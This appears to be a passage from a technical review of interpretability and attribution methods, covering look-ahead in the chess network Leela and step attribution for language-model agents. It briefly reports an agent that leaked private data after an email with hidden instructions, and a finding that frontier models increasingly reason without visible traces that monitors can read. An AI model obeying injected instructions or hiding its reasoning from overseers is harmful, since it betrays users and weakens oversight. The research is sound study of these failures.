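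Stockfish finds its moves by searching a tree of future positions, and the maps don't show that tree. In one puzzle, Stockfish sacrifices its queen on h7. The king has to capture it, and a rook then gives checkmate on h5 while a bishop guards the king's escape square. The map correctly marks the queen, rook and bishop, but it doesn't show the order of the moves. The map of the toy player whose sacrifice depended on two later conditions has the same limitation. The puzzle's map also can't mark h5, because the method scores squares by removing the pieces on them and h5 is empty. Puri and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

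### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

An empty square can matter a lot to a network that looks ahead, because a piece may land there later. Leela's design makes this possible to test because its network, a 15-layer transformer, keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. It computes a move's score from the final numbers at the squares where the piece starts and lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that it might also store information about future moves on those moves' squares.

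They needed positions in which look-ahead was likely to matter. From 900,000 Lichess puzzles, they kept those that met three conditions:

- A much smaller network gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at most 10 percent.
- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50 percent when it reached the position in question.
- The smaller network gave the opponent's reply at least 50 percent, so the reply was easy to predict.

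About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 percent, remained. In 83 percent of them, compared with 47 percent of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the solver's first move, usually because the opponent captures a piece the solver has sacrificed. The results therefore apply to difficult tactical positions, and were weaker in puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares.

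Activation patching required an altered version of each puzzle in which the winning move no longer worked. A program tried adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. It kept changes that lowered Leela's probability for the original move below 10 percent, and chose the one that affected the smaller network least. This excluded obvious changes, such as a new pawn attacking the square where the winning move lands. Jenner and colleagues then ran Leela on the original position but replaced the numbers for one square in one layer with those from the altered position.

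They measured the effect in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct move. In layer 10, patching the square where the solver's *next* move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. For comparison, they patched each of the 61 other squares, leaving out the first move's landing square and the altered square. The largest of these 61 effects in each puzzle averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50 percent to 37 percent. Using the largest effect favours the other squares in this comparison.

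### From the later move to the present one

Information about a later move can affect the current choice only if it reaches the current move's destination square. Attention heads, which pass information between squares in a chess transformer, can carry it there. Each of Leela's 360 heads has 4,096 attention weights, one for every ordered pair of squares.

When Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one at a time, one head in layer 12 had a much larger average effect than any other. In 29.8 percent of puzzles, its largest weight connected the landing square of the solver's next move to that of the current move. Setting this one weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. But in puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, the other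 weights mattered more, so the head may do something else there.

Other heads seem to compute what the later move would achieve. Their weights follow the legal moves of one type of piece, and the researchers found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When the solver's next move was with a rook, they blocked information leaving the rook's landing square in the rook heads only, but kept the connection to its starting square. Leela could still represent the rook's move but had less access to its consequences. In 60 percent of puzzles, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

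Finally, they trained a probe to find the landing square of the solver's next move. Given the landing square $t_1$ of the present move, it assigns each square $y$ a probability:

$$\Pr(y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\!\left(h_y^{\top}U^{\top}V h_{t_1} + c\right)$$

Here $h_y$ is Leela's list of numbers for square $y$, and the probe learns $U$, $V$ and $c$. The probe was right 92 percent of the time after layer 12, compared with 15 percent for a probe of an untrained copy of Leela. A probe of the smaller network would be a stronger baseline, because it would show how much a probe can read from any trained chess network.

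In the conference version of their paper, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues report similar patching results for Leela's estimate of its chance of winning. This is expected because the estimate and the choice of move share the same 15 layers.

### Two explanations of a knight sacrifice

Jenner and colleagues work through a position in which White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to capture it with the h-pawn, which opens the h-file. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. In the altered version, a piece on h6 blocks the rook's path to the king.

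SARFA's scoring rule and the patching results would lead to different accounts of this move:

| Square | Contents | Map made by removing pieces | Patching Leela's activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| d4 | White's rook | High score, since there is no mate without the rook | Starting squares generally have small effects |
| h6 | Empty | No score | Largest effect in an early layer |
| h4 | Empty | No score | Large effect in middle layers |
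| g6 | Empty | No score | Largest effect in late layers |

The map identifies a piece that the sacrifice depends on. Patching shows that the important difference between the two positions is first on the altered square, then on the square where the rook will land, and finally on the square where the knight lands now. All three squares are empty, so a map made by removing pieces can't mark any of them.

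Puri and colleagues suggest a method that adds pieces, which would close part of this gap. It would mark h6, since a piece there prevents the mate, and probably h4 too. But, like any map of the input, it wouldn't show how the program reached its choice. Only the patching result shows that Leela has information on h4 partway through its computation and that its preference for the knight move depends on that information.

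Whether this amounts to look-ahead is disputed. A reader commenting on Jenner's post about the project, also titled *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, argued that Leela may have learned a pattern several moves long. The pattern would be to play the knight to g6 when the king is on h8, its escape square is covered and a rook can reach the h-file. Training would add exceptions, such as when an enemy knight guards h4. A network that used this pattern would also need information about h4, so patching that square would have much the same effect.

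Jenner replied that patterns and general algorithms lie on a continuum, and guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle. The best evidence against Leela using a collection of narrow patterns is that the same attention heads matter across many different positions. As a sharper test, the reader proposed training a network to choose moves and to predict forced checkmates, but leaving one type of mate out of the checkmate training only. A network that follows its own moves forward should still predict that mate, while one that relies on familiar patterns should miss it. Jenner expected the result to depend on how broad the omitted type was and how much of the network the two tasks shared.

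According to the post, the mechanisms seem much rarer in random positions than in the selected puzzles. A map of an ordinary quiet move may therefore leave out much less.

### The seventh move and the second line

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) applied the same methods to longer puzzles. Cruz counts each player's turn as one move, starting with the current turn, so the fifth and seventh moves are the solver's third and fourth.

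The landing square of the fifth move affected Leela's present choice in most types of puzzle. The effect was strong when the third and fourth moves landed on the same square, as when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, but barely visible when the fourth and fifth moves landed on the same square. For the seventh move, patching had a small effect, and a probe did only slightly better than one trained on a random network. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

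The layer-12 head also carried information from these later squares. It mattered more in puzzles that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer mattered more in other puzzles. The opponent's moves were harder to interpret, because probes could find their squares with high accuracy but patching those squares had no significant direct effect. Leela may use the information in a form spread over several squares, or may not need it to choose a move.

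A network that looks ahead along only one line isn't searching, since it could fall back on a safe move if that line failed. To look for a second line, Cruz selected puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves a probability of at least 30 percent each and was confident about how both lines would continue. Only 609 of about four million puzzles met all the conditions.

Patching the square of the later move in one line often raised the odds of the first move in the *other* line. This is good evidence that Leela represents both lines in the same pass, but weaker evidence that it compares them. The probabilities of all moves add up to 1, so weakening one line makes the other more likely even if the network scores each line separately. The layer-12 head did seem to process the two lines independently. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't determine whether Leela plans or matches sophisticated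 patterns.

Cruz also built positions by hand in which two first moves each led to mate. In one position, Leela played neither move, although the layer-12 head still attended weakly to the squares of both mates.

### Solutions that the last layers discard

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, since revised), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek found thousands of similar cases using a logit lens, which shows what move a network would choose if its computation stopped early. For each layer, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed the result to the part of Leela that outputs moves. These truncated versions of Leela played better the more layers they included. Adding the last layer raised the rating from 1,670 to 2,268 in one tournament.

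On some puzzles, however, an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first, but the full network output a different one. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using filters like those of Jenner's team, they collected 8,648 of them, along with 23,601 that Leela solved. They also required Leela to find the rest of the solution once given the first move. Almost half the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate.

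An intermediate layer might find such a move by luck, because early layers tend to favour forcing moves, and the correct move is a check in 76.9 percent of forgotten puzzles and a capture in 77.9 percent. The researchers therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on forgotten puzzles. Patching the landing square of the solver's next move again had an unusually large effect, and a probe found that square up to 79 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles. In one forgotten mate in two, setting the single weight in the layer-12 head to zero lowered the probability of the winning move from 5.8 to 1.0 percent, so look-ahead was supporting that move even though Leela played another.

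The discarded moves have something in common. In 87.3 percent of forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3 percent Leela plays a quiet move instead. To measure this preference, Sandmann and colleagues took features such as king safety from an older version of Stockfish and calculated how much each layer's preferred moves would change them on average:

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s_m)-c(s)\big]$$

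Here $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that layer $\ell$ gives to move $m$, $c$ is the feature, and $s_m$ is the position after the move. Early and middle layers favoured threats against the opponent, while later layers gave more weight to protecting Leela's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

They then changed the activations in layer 13, just before the last layer, in a direction that made Leela give less weight to the opponent's threats. Leela then played 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles correctly. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had solved before. Changes in random directions helped much less.

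This shows that a preference for safety contributes to the mistakes, but 71.7 percent may overstate its share. Puzzles reward sacrifices, so almost any push towards aggressive play should help. With the same change, the network also solved 34.4 percent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, where it had no earlier solution to recover.

The training objective doesn't explain the mistakes. Leela's network learns to match the moves its tree search examines most. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93.1 percent of its visits on the correct move, so training on these positions would have rewarded the solution. A tendency toward safe play that usually works well seems to have carried over to positions where it is wrong.

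### When a mechanism is present but doesn't decide the move

Suppose a sacrifice gains 4 points from look-ahead and loses 3 to a preference for safety, while a quiet move scores 2. The sacrifice totals 1, so the network plays the quiet move. Blocking look-ahead lowers the sacrifice to −3. If these are the only two moves, the sacrifice's log odds fall by 4, a very large effect, but the network still plays the quiet move. Removing only the preference for safety raises the sacrifice to 4, so the network plays it.

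Researchers who measured only the probability of the correct move would detect look-ahead here and could mistake it for the cause of the decision. Jenner and colleagues were less likely to make this mistake because they studied only puzzles that Leela solves. They excluded failed puzzles because nobody knows which line to look for in them. But this also meant that look-ahead and the move always agreed in their sample, so they could not have found cases in which something else overrode look-ahead.

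Even in solved puzzles, a move can lose probability and remain the network's favourite. A fall of 1.88 in log odds takes a move from 90 percent to 58 percent. To show that look-ahead decided a move, researchers have to block the look-ahead and check whether the network chooses differently. Sandmann and colleagues did this with forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move was still the favourite just before the last layer. Cutting the one weight in the layer-12 head removed that move from first place in 29.9 percent of these puzzles. In the rest, other routes through the network were enough to keep it first.

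A saliency map of a forgotten puzzle could mislead in the opposite direction, by suggesting that Leela never found the mate. A map of the quiet move would mark the pieces that the quiet move depends on and might leave the mating pieces blank. Someone trying to correct the mistake might then train Leela on more mating patterns, although Leela had already found the mate and the fault lies in later layers.

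## Attribution for language-model agents over a long task

At each step, a language-model agent receives the transcript so far, which contains the user's request, the agent's earlier reasoning and actions, and the results from its tools, such as the contents of a file or web page. The agent writes its next action as text, and a program carries it out and adds the result to the transcript. Most of the agent's memory is therefore part of its input, as with a frame stack, so an attribution method can score old steps directly.

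A language-model agent's own actions produce much of the input to its final action. An early action determines which results come back, and the agent's notes on those results influence what it does next. A step can therefore matter through what it caused, even if the final action barely depends on the step's text.

### A wrong file at step 3

Suppose a programming agent has to correct the tax rate in a billing program. At step 3 it opens an outdated copy of the settings file. At step 8 it writes a note that the rate is in that file, and at step 20 it edits the outdated copy. The bills stay wrong because the program reads the current copy.

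Let $H$ be the transcript before step 20 and $a$ the wrong edit. Leave-one-out attribution deletes one step $i$ and measures how much less likely the edit becomes:

$$s_i = \log p(a \mid H) - \log p(a \mid H \setminus i)$$

Suppose the edit has a probability of 0.90 given the full transcript, 0.88 without step 3, 0.86 without the note and 0.05 without either. Deleting only step 3 gives a score of 0.02 and deleting only the note gives 0.05, but deleting both gives 2.9. Each makes the other redundant, as in the earlier example of $\max(x_1, x_2)$.

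To measure the effect of step 3, an experimenter has to restore the files, make the agent open the current copy instead, and let it continue. If the agent makes the wrong edit in 90 percent of runs from the outdated copy and 5 percent of runs from the current one, opening the outdated copy raised the probability of that edit by 85 percentage points. The note at step 8 no longer hides the effect, because the agent writes a different note after opening the current copy.

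Such reruns need a fair comparison. Suppose the agent opens the outdated copy 40 percent of the time when it chooses again at step 3. A rerun from step 2 then ends in the wrong edit 39 percent of the time, down from 90 percent, even if step 2 only listed a directory. The improvement comes from the new choice at step 3. The experimenter should instead compare two sets of reruns, one that keeps the original step 2 and one that replaces it. Both would end in the wrong edit 39 percent of the time, so the comparison would assign no blame to step 2.

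Aghzal, Geva and colleagues write in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents* that after a wrong decision, an agent may carry out many steps correctly before anything visibly fails. Researchers who study only the moment of failure may therefore be examining the wrong step.

### Scoring a finished transcript

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, score each past observation or action by revealing the transcript one entry at a time. If $C_{\le i}$ is the transcript up to entry $i$, the entry's score is

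$$g_i = \log p(a \mid C_{\le i}) - \log p(a \mid C_{\le i-1})$$

This method does better on the file example because the wrong edit becomes much more likely once step 3 appears, and the note adds little. The method then scores each sentence in the highest-scoring entries by how much the action depends on it and how well the sentence supports the action on its own.

The method was tried on eight trajectories of an agent built on Llama-3.1-70B. In one, a financial assistant with instructions to be frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The highest-scoring entry was the user's earlier report that an expensive laptop had helped earn $800. In another, an assistant leaked private data after reading an email with hidden instructions, and the method singled out the first sentence of those instructions.

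Five people marked the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and Qian and colleagues used the sentences that all five marked as the ground truth. The method's top sentence was one of these 94 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for leave-one-out. Both figures are rounded multiples of one sixteenth, so the difference probably comes from two items. The test also measures agreement with human readers, who could be wrong about what influenced the model. A gradient method ran out of memory on the longer cases.

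Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, built a much larger test with 1,351 trajectories. They treated a tool call and its result as one unit. Each trajectory has one labelled main cause, and some harmful actions also have a chain of contributing steps. A language model helped to write the labels, another model call checked them, and people reviewed them. The table shows how often each method ranked the main cause first, depending on whether it came directly before the action or further back:

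| Behaviour to explain | One entry at a time: directly before | Further back | Leave-one-out: directly before | Further back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful action | 41.3% | 30.1% | 85.2% | 36.8% |
| Refusal | 18.0% | 12.7% | 94.6% | 44.6% |
| Action the user wanted | 100% | 46.9% | 100% | 12.0% |

The perfect scores mean little because those cases usually had only two candidates. In the other cases, leave-one-out did well when the cause came directly before the action and much worse when it didn't. The average distance in each part of the benchmark was only two to four units, far less than in the file example.

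Leave-one-out did worst overall on the actions users wanted, although the paper's text describes these as consistently easier to explain than the other two kinds. A likely reason for the poor result is that the user's request, usually the main cause of such an action, becomes redundant after several steps because the agent's own actions make it easy to guess. Leave-one-out also found the steps that carried out a harmful action far more often than the earlier steps through which an attacker's influence had spread.

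Other methods score different units. *AgentSHAP* (2025) gives each tool a Shapley value, which shows how much the agent's answers depend on having that tool but not which use of it mattered. The method estimates these values from a sample because computing exact values takes twice as much work with each added tool.

### Asking a model which step failed

An approach that takes less compute is to give the transcript of a failed run to a language model and ask for the earliest step that caused the failure. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested 12 models on Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs with labelled mistakes. On transcripts that averaged 9 steps, the best model, GPT-5.6 Terra, identified the right step 52 percent of the time. On transcripts that averaged 29 steps, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, at 39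 percent.

Zheng and colleagues also trained linear probes on the activations of smaller models as the models read the transcripts. Qwen2.5-7B named the right step at most 14 percent of the time on the shorter transcripts and 7 percent on the longer ones, but a probe of the same model found it 48 and 29 percent of the time. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the models contain information about the mistake that does not appear in their answers.

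The comparison favours the probes because they learned from labelled examples and the model did not. A probe could have learned where mistakes tend to occur in this benchmark. A baseline using only each step's position and the name of the agent that wrote it would show how much this matters. The test set also seems to contain only 28 of the longer transcripts, since the scores are all multiples of 1/28.

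### Replacing a step and running the agent again

Labeling a step as the cause of a failure is a judgment that a rerun can test. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that a reporting standard should include such a test.

*CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step with a corrected version, reruns the later steps and checks whether the task succeeds. A language model proposes $K$ corrections for each step, and the step counts as responsible if any of them works. This finds steps where a correction could have saved the run, but those may not be the steps where it went wrong. In the file example, a correction at step 19 that told the agent to check which copy the program reads would also fix the bill. Because only one of the $K$ corrections has to work, a step can also count as responsible by luck, a problem shared by the best-case figures for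 the Sokoban probes.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead draws a new version of the step from the same agent and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. It includes a rule for what it calls the "run-forward confound", which seems to be the problem with step 2 in the file example. Its tests used artificial cases with known causes.

The most detailed results on resampling come from written reasoning, where there are no tools to run. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten difficult mathematics problems, with one correct and one incorrect solution for each. Their method has three steps:

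1. Cut the reasoning off just before sentence $S_i$ and let the model continue to a final answer 100 times. Each continuation begins with a new sentence $T_i$.
2. Cut it off just after $S_i$ and do the same.
3. Discard the continuations in which $T_i$ means nearly the same as $S_i$, and compare the final answers.

The sentence's importance is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

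where $A$ is the answer with the original sentence and $A'$ the answer with a different one. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that SARFA also uses. Here it measures the sentence's total effect, including everything the model goes on to write because of it.

One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five base-16 digits need four binary digits each, which gives 20. In sentence 13, it decided to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, which led to the correct answer, 19. Resampling showed a large rise in accuracy at that sentence. An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, missed the sentence because the model had not yet done the calculation.

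The same difference appeared across the 20 solutions. Sentences that carried out calculations seemed most important with immediate answers, but with resampling, sentences that set a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more, because the calculations often followed from them.

To estimate direct effects, Bogdan and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one sentence and measured how much its predictions changed for each later sentence of the fixed text. The results agreed only weakly with those from resampling, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because the two methods measure different things, but blocking attention also puts the model in a situation that did not occur in training.

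Resampling takes a lot of computation. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The continuations sampled just after one sentence can be reused as those from just before the next, so testing every sentence takes about 14,400 continuations. If each covers half the solution on average, the model has to write about 30 million tokens to explain one solution, roughly 7,000 times the solution's length. Bogdan and colleagues reduced the computation by skipping sentences that came after the model had settled on an answer.

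In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues offer a method that scores a fixed piece of reasoning using less compute. The number of passes through the model grows only in proportion to the number of units. But because the text is fixed, the method cannot show what the model would have written instead.

Resampling can also underestimate a step's effect. According to *Thought Branches* (2025), reasoning models often write a deleted idea again a few sentences later. If the billing agent opened the current file in a resampled step 3 but returned to the outdated copy at step 5, step 3 would seem to have little effect. *Thought Branches* therefore also measures what happens when an idea is absent from the whole continuation, which requires intervening repeatedly.

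For agents that use tools, each continuation also has to start with the environment in the same state. An experimenter can restore a folder of files, but can't undo changes to a live website or unsend an email. A simulated environment avoids this problem, but the results then depend on how closely it resembles the real one.

### From the transcript to the network

Even perfectly accurate attribution scores for every step would miss reasoning that the agent never wrote down. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The transcript therefore omits part of the agent's state, because some intermediate conclusions exist only in the network's activations.

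Mohamed Aghzal, Mor Geva and three co-authors made a broader case for looking inside the network in *Understanding LLM Agents Requires a Chain of Attribution* (2026). *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) summarises the argument that explaining an agent takes several levels of attribution, combining analysis of its behaviour with study of its internal mechanisms. In the file example, reruns could identify step 3 as decisive. Leave-one-out at that step might then show that the agent chose the outdated copy because a search had listed it first, and researchers could use activation patching to look for the part of the network that carried this preference.

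So far, the internal level has added little to the others. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had AI agents predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that read only the transcript. Two case studies from November 2026 show in more detail what internal methods can find.

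### Page elements that do not exist

Aghzal and colleagues studied a web agent built on Qwen2.5-7B. At each step, the prompt listed every action available on the current page, but 32.6 percent of the agent's 2,071 actions were not on the list. In a task to find a used car, for example, the agent tried to type into a search box that the page didn't have.

A linear probe could predict these mistakes before the agent had written anything. Given one invented action and one valid one, it ranked the invented action as more likely to be a mistake 80 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that the agent may have already settled on a strategy, but the probe could also have detected the kinds of page on which the agent often fails.

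The researchers then changed the activations along the direction that a probe had learned. This corrected up to 85 percent of invented actions and turned 7 percent of valid ones into invented ones. With the original mix of actions, the share of invented actions would fall from 32.6 to about 10 percent. This is good evidence that the direction affects the agent's choice. However, the direction came from a probe at a later point, where the agent begins to name the page element, so the result doesn't confirm that the agent had decided before it started writing. Both the probe and the intervention worked much less well when the researchers presented the same list of actions in a different format.

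Attempts to find the responsible parts of the network were less successful. The best combination of changes to attention heads and other layers corrected only 8.9 percent of the invented actions. Patching showed that the list of available actions influenced the invented action "Search", but it did not show which property of the list mattered.

The important part of the input also varied. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same page element before. It could recover the element's name from its earlier actions, so adding noise to the list did not change its choice. A score for the list alone would understate the list's role in these steps, just as leave-one-out does in the file example.

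The researchers also tried to create matching pairs of valid and invented actions by removing the agent's chosen action from the list. The agent invented an action in only 38 percent of these cases and chose another valid one in the rest. After one more step, the two runs had reached such different pages that comparing their activations no longer isolated a single change. The methods could therefore predict and often correct the mistake, but they did not explain how the agent made it.

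### Action values that do not decide the action

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked whether agents choose poorly because they lack information about which action is better. They tested three language models in two environments. In Grid, the agent crosses a 5-by-5 map and sees only the squares next to it, though its prompt keeps what it saw earlier. In WebShop, it searches a simulated shop for a product that fits a description. The agents often went back and forth between the same actions. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 81 percent of its Grid episodes and reached the goal in only 13 percent.

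Luo and colleagues trained linear probes to read the relative value of the available actions from the hidden activations. In Grid, the value of a move depended on the shortest remaining path, given the walls the agent had seen. In WebShop, they estimated the value of clicking on a product by letting the agent continue 40 times from that click.

In Grid, the probe identified the best move while the agent chose a worse one in 34 to 58 percent of the situations tested, depending on the model. The reverse happened in at most 1.8 percent. In WebShop, the figures were 40 to 44 percent and 8 to 13 percent. The activations therefore contained enough information for a better choice.

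It is less certain that the agents had ranked the actions themselves. The probes were trained on correct values, and the walls were also easy to decode from the activations. On such a small map, a probe might approximate the best move with a weighted sum of wall positions. The probe beat a rule that moves straight towards the goal, but that rule ignores walls, so the comparison doesn't exclude this possibility.

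Changing the activations along the probe's direction had small and inconsistent effects on the agents' choices. This can happen even when a probe is perfectly accurate. Suppose the activations are $h_1 = v + n$ and $h_2 = n$, where $v$ is the value of an action and $n$ is unrelated to it. A probe can recover $v$ as $h_1 - h_2$, so its direction is $(1, -1)$. But when $v$ rises by 1 and $n$ stays fixed, the activations move by $(1, 0)$. If the next layer computes $h_1 + h_2$, this change raises its output by 1, but moving the activations along the probe's direction has no effect on it.

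Luo and colleagues therefore learned a second direction from how the activations change when the values change. In Grid, for example, they compared the activations for the same observation with a square marked as blocked and with it marked as free. Changing the activations along this direction influenced the agents' choices more consistently, especially in later layers.

They then used the probe to identify the better action and the second direction to push the agent towards it. In WebShop, this raised Qwen2.5-32B's average reward from 0.358 to 0.452, on a scale from 0 to 1. So the agent could act on this information when the researchers strengthened its influence, although the intervention also relied on a probe trained on value estimates from 40 continuations per click.
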